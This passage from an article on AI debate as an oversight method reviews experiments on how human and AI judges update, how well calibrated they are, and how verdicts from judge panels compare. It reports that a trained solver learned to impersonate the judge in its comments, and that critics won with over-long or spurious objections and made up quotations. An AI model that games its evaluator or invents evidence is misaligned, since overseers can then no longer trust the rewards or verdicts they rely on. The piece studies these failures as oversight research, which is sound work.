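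The sketch treats instability as a threat mainly to usefulness, because the protocol would give no answer to an unstable question. Giving no answer keeps the company safe only if it does not act on research that debate has failed to confirm.

As an extra precaution, the company would debate each finished research paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. Repetition helps when each debate has a fair chance of exposing a false result, but it does little against an obfuscated argument, because ten passes with a likelihood ratio of 1.001 each give a combined ratio of only 1.01.

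The researchers concluded that their argument was "not that strong with current techniques". The corrected theorem and the protocol with random checks supply part of the missing mathematics, but neither shows that real research questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the sketch, has proposed testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau admitted it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

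## How human and AI judges change their minds in experiments

The theory of debate depends on how judges respond to what debaters show them, and experimenters have measured this with both people and AI models. In many of these experiments, the debaters quote a text the judge has never seen, so the judge receives new facts. An experiment tests the problem of old evidence directly only if the judge has the same material as the debaters.

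### Debates about a hidden story

The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common design. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read, and they can show the judge quotations certified as genuine. The judge chooses between two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In consultancy, the comparison condition, one speaker argues for the right answer half the time.

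Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not make people more accurate on such reading questions. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy, although Kenton and colleagues note that debate worked with strong human debaters and not with GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the errors in the consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that debates between AI models also helped weaker judges, and helped more when the team optimized the debaters to be persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant gain in judge accuracy from training models to debate.

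Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, included problems in mathematics, programming and logic that the judge could read in full. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, debate had little advantage on these problems over letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

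Elasky and colleagues published the closest test of the old-evidence question in May 2026. In their experiments, the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In a debate, a critic also read the answer and could agree or disagree with it. The researchers wanted to find out whether such verdicts could serve as rewards in training.

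The table shows how much the judge's score changed when the researchers added a critic. The score weights the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers equally. The last two columns show the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which its written reasoning included a check of its own.

| Debater and judge | Change in score, in points | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
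| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the first shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. Debate helped mostly by making these judges less likely to accept wrong answers. A bounded judge can therefore benefit from an argument about material it already has.

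In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. After hearing a critic, the judges also checked less often and tended to summarize its opinion instead. Both problems occurred in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds a mathematics experiment and gives a simpler explanation, that the judge must be above some threshold of capability. Their paper had found that the judge's raw capability did not predict which pairs would benefit, but five pairs are too few to settle the matter.

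Because this critic was free to agree, a judge who knew that it was more reliable could reasonably have deferred to it. In the first three rows, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's own, as they would be if the judges had copied the critic. The checks in the judges' written reasoning suggest that they did more than copy. But Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a model's explanation can leave out factors that influenced its answer, so these checks may not have determined the verdicts.

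People can find it hard to judge an argument even one step at a time. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each person saw a single step. The method caught some invalid arguments, but judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Training debaters against a fixed judge

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could also read the whole mathematics problem and solution. The judge never changed during training, so any change in its verdicts came from the arguments it read.

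Without a critic, the solver (the model being trained) learned to add comments that impersonated the judge. About 30% of the way through training, it did this in roughly 90% of its solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

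The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. They think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They also describe another team's experiment in which solutions became more accurate while the critic won with spurious objections.

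Judges can also respond too little to good arguments. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic to persuade the judge of the right verdict. This critic improved only slowly, although another critic, trained to give verdicts itself, learned to give accurate ones. They suspect that the judge was stubborn, or that its verdicts were too noisy for the first critic to learn from.

### Ten unfamiliar topics

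In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people, each of whom made one set of judgements. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules.

Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not developed reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the choice was whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights and so restricted an existing market, or paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements for three rounds, and the participant chose again.

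No text was hidden from the participants, but the debates gave them new facts. In the debate on supersonic flight, one debater mentions that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. A participant who had never heard of Concorde would have learned about it from a speaker with a stake in the verdict. Because the human results reflect both new facts and new arguments, they cannot show how much people gained from the arguments alone.

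Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = .028) and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% after consultancy (p = 1.0). Each p-value, adjusted for the number of comparisons, is the probability of a change at least this large if the procedure had no effect.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 38 | 41 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
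| Right at the end | 53 | 39 |

The final score is weak evidence for debate, since 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than the 46 that guessing would give on average. The switches in people's answers are stronger evidence. After a debate, people who had been wrong were more likely to switch (35%) than people who had been right (11%). After a consultancy, the two groups switched at about the same rate (41% and 44%).

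Participants' prior beliefs still affected their accuracy after debate. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began by believing the true general statement, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who began by believing the false one. The remaining gap is compatible with good updating, because someone who starts with a false belief needs more evidence to reach the right answer.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.56% on the first question and 58.43% on the second. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transferred, but the result (p = 1.0, with a 95% interval of 49% to 67% for the second figure) does not establish this. Transfer would be a useful test of coherence, because a judge who learns that Concorde carried passengers should also become more confident that a supersonic aircraft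 involved in an accident in 2000 was on a commercial flight.

### AI models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave these debates to AI judges. The table shows the results for judges that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
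| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

The paper's title states that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate, but GPT-5.2 did. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy after debate could be due to chance, though its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56% (p = .041). Even then, it was right far more often than the human participants.

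The AI judges started with high scores, probably because the relevant facts were in their training data. For them, the debates were closer to arguments from old evidence. The changes for the first five models averaged almost exactly zero. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which fits the difference between their human and AI results. The gains that Elasky and colleagues found on programming problems and puzzles show that debate must also help in other ways.

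In other runs, the researchers told AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50.25% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its assigned belief, with accuracy rising from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and falling from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. The researchers had asked the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction instead of failing to update.

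### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%. Three independent judges who were each right 57.6% of the time would reach 61.3% by majority vote, so much of the advantage over single judges may come from pooling separate answers. Accuracy did not improve among people who discussed the debate after reading it, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

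When a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement through discussion, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). Copies in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. Following a majority is reasonable if its members reached their views independently, but here the researchers created the majority by assigning beliefs to copies of one model.

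Discussion improved the accuracy of more varied seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). The judges on these panels differed in both their underlying models and the personal backgrounds the researchers told them to adopt, so it is unclear which difference helped. Expanding a panel from three judges to seven had no reliable effect on its final accuracy.

### Following a single speaker

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The AI speakers argued from reference sources that the judges had not read, so the judges received new facts.

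In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The paper reports a 15.2-point improvement for people with mainstream beliefs, which is the gap between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, and about half of the gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate.

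The consultancy figures also show how readily people followed a single speaker. Judges agreed with the consultant's side in 225 of the 448 sessions at the start and in about 327 (73%) by the end, although the consultant was right in only 218.

A judge who knows that the consultant's side was chosen at random should not expect, on average, to become more confident in that side. These figures count answers, not credences, so they could fit this principle if most of the people who switched were only just persuaded. But that is unlikely, because the judges were overconfident, especially when they reported confidence above 80%.

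Among judges who started out disagreeing with the consultant, 74.7% switched when the consultant was right and 50.7% switched when the consultant was wrong. Switching was therefore evidence for the consultant's side, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Even a judge who started undecided should have raised their credence in that side only to about 0.6. Zhang and colleagues describe a fact-checking study in which AI explanations helped people work faster but also persuaded them of plausible wrong answers.

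### Does confidence track accuracy?

When a well-calibrated judge gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. The Brier score, a common measure of probability judgements, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Rahman and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. By this measure, judges who heard a debate did slightly better than someone who always says 50%, and judges who heard a consultant did much worse.

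In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges' average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after debate and from 57 to 73 after consultancy, but the consultancy judges did not become more accurate. Rising confidence can be reasonable, because a Bayesian judge expects useful evidence to make it more confident in whichever answer it ends up favouring, but it also expects to be right more often.

Carro and colleagues' confidence scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a rating of 68 need not mean a probability of 68%. Still, judges were more often correct when they gave high ratings after debate. Accuracy was 61.3% across all the answers pooled for this analysis and 75.0% among those with confidence of at least 85. Someone relying on such judges could act on verdicts rated 85 or higher and send the rest for further checking, but only 27.6% of answers met that threshold.

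### The last word and the extra round

The order of the speeches should not affect a judge who conditionalizes correctly on the same total information. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, compared two debate formats on 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged debates between four more capable models. In the simultaneous format, each debater wrote its speech for a round without seeing the other's. In the sequential format, the second debater read the first one's speech before replying. The judge was significantly biased towards the second debater in the sequential format.

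Order alone may not explain the second debater's advantage. They had an extra chance to attack the other side's argument, and nobody could answer their final speech. They may have won partly by making better arguments. The researchers could not test this by swapping the speeches, because the second speech responds to the first. Either way, a good judge would consider how the first debater might have replied to the final speech. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment could not measure how much the bias reduces accuracy.

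A judge should also not update again when a point is repeated, because that would count the same evidence twice. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the three pairs where debate helped. This is reassuring, but the result would be the same if the judge had already decided after the first speeches.

Kenton and colleagues found no advantage from an extra round with the standard judge, but an extra round helped when they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The extra round let the solver reply, and a reply can give a judge new information, so a judge that updates on it isn't necessarily counting anything twice.

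A direct test of repetition would have one debater restate a point in new words without adding anything. Neither team ran this test.

### Credences that drift as a model reasons

A judge who can predict which way its credence will move should already have moved it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models meet this standard. They asked six models about future events, controversial opinions and whether a conference would accept a research paper. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated the credence it expressed at successive points. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

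change in credence = M × earlier credence + a constant

The Martingale score, M, should be zero for a Bayesian. If M is positive, credences that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, so the model becomes more entrenched in its original view. If M is 0.1, a credence that starts at 0.9 rises on average by 0.04 more per step than one that starts at 0.5.

When models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for controversial opinions. Instructions to think critically reduced M only slightly. In the forecasting tests, predictions tended to be worse in setups where M was further from zero.

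He et al. also had each model debate a copy of itself. The drift was statistically significant in 0 of 18 setups on forecasting, 4 of 18 on controversial opinions and 11 of 18 on research papers. Debate may reduce entrenchment on some subjects, but several of the debate scores that were not significant were as large as significant scores from models reasoning alone. The experiment also tested the debaters themselves rather than weaker judges listening to them.

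Random errors in estimating the first credence would push M below zero, so they cannot explain the positive scores. A harder explanation to rule out is that a model already favours a conclusion when it starts writing and expresses it more strongly as it goes on, so the text changes more than the credence does.

A model can score zero and still update badly. A model that raised every credence by 0.1 would score zero, because the constant would absorb the change. A model whose credences moved at random, regardless of where they started, would also score zero.

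### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose two judges both start with a credence of 0.4 that the timing bug is present and hear the same demonstration that the bug would cause the crashes. With Garber's numbers, a judge who ends up 80% sure of the demonstration should move to 0.63. One judge does this, but the other moves to 0.99 because the debater sounds fluent. Both now answer that the bug is present, so an experimenter who measures only accuracy gives them the same score.

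Accuracy also misses changes in confidence that do not cross 0.5. A judge who moves from 0.55 to 0.9 gives the same answer before and after. Comparing confidence with accuracy over many debates would show whether a judge who regularly moves to 0.99 is overconfident, but not whether the argument or its fluency persuaded the judge.

Experimenters could test this by giving judges the log, the code and the job schedule, and asking three questions before the debate: how confident they are that the bug is present, how confident they are that it would cause the crashes if it were present, and how confident they would be that it is present if they learned that it would cause the crashes. After the debate, experimenters could ask the first two questions again and compare the change in each judge's confidence that the bug is present with the change implied by that judge's earlier answers. Carro et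 al. and Rahman et al. recorded judges' answers and confidence before and after debate, but did not ask the third question.

The experimenters could also plant a flaw in half of the demonstrations while keeping their length and style the same. If a judge's beliefs changed as much after the flawed demonstrations as after the sound ones, the judge would not be responding to whether the bug entails the crashes.
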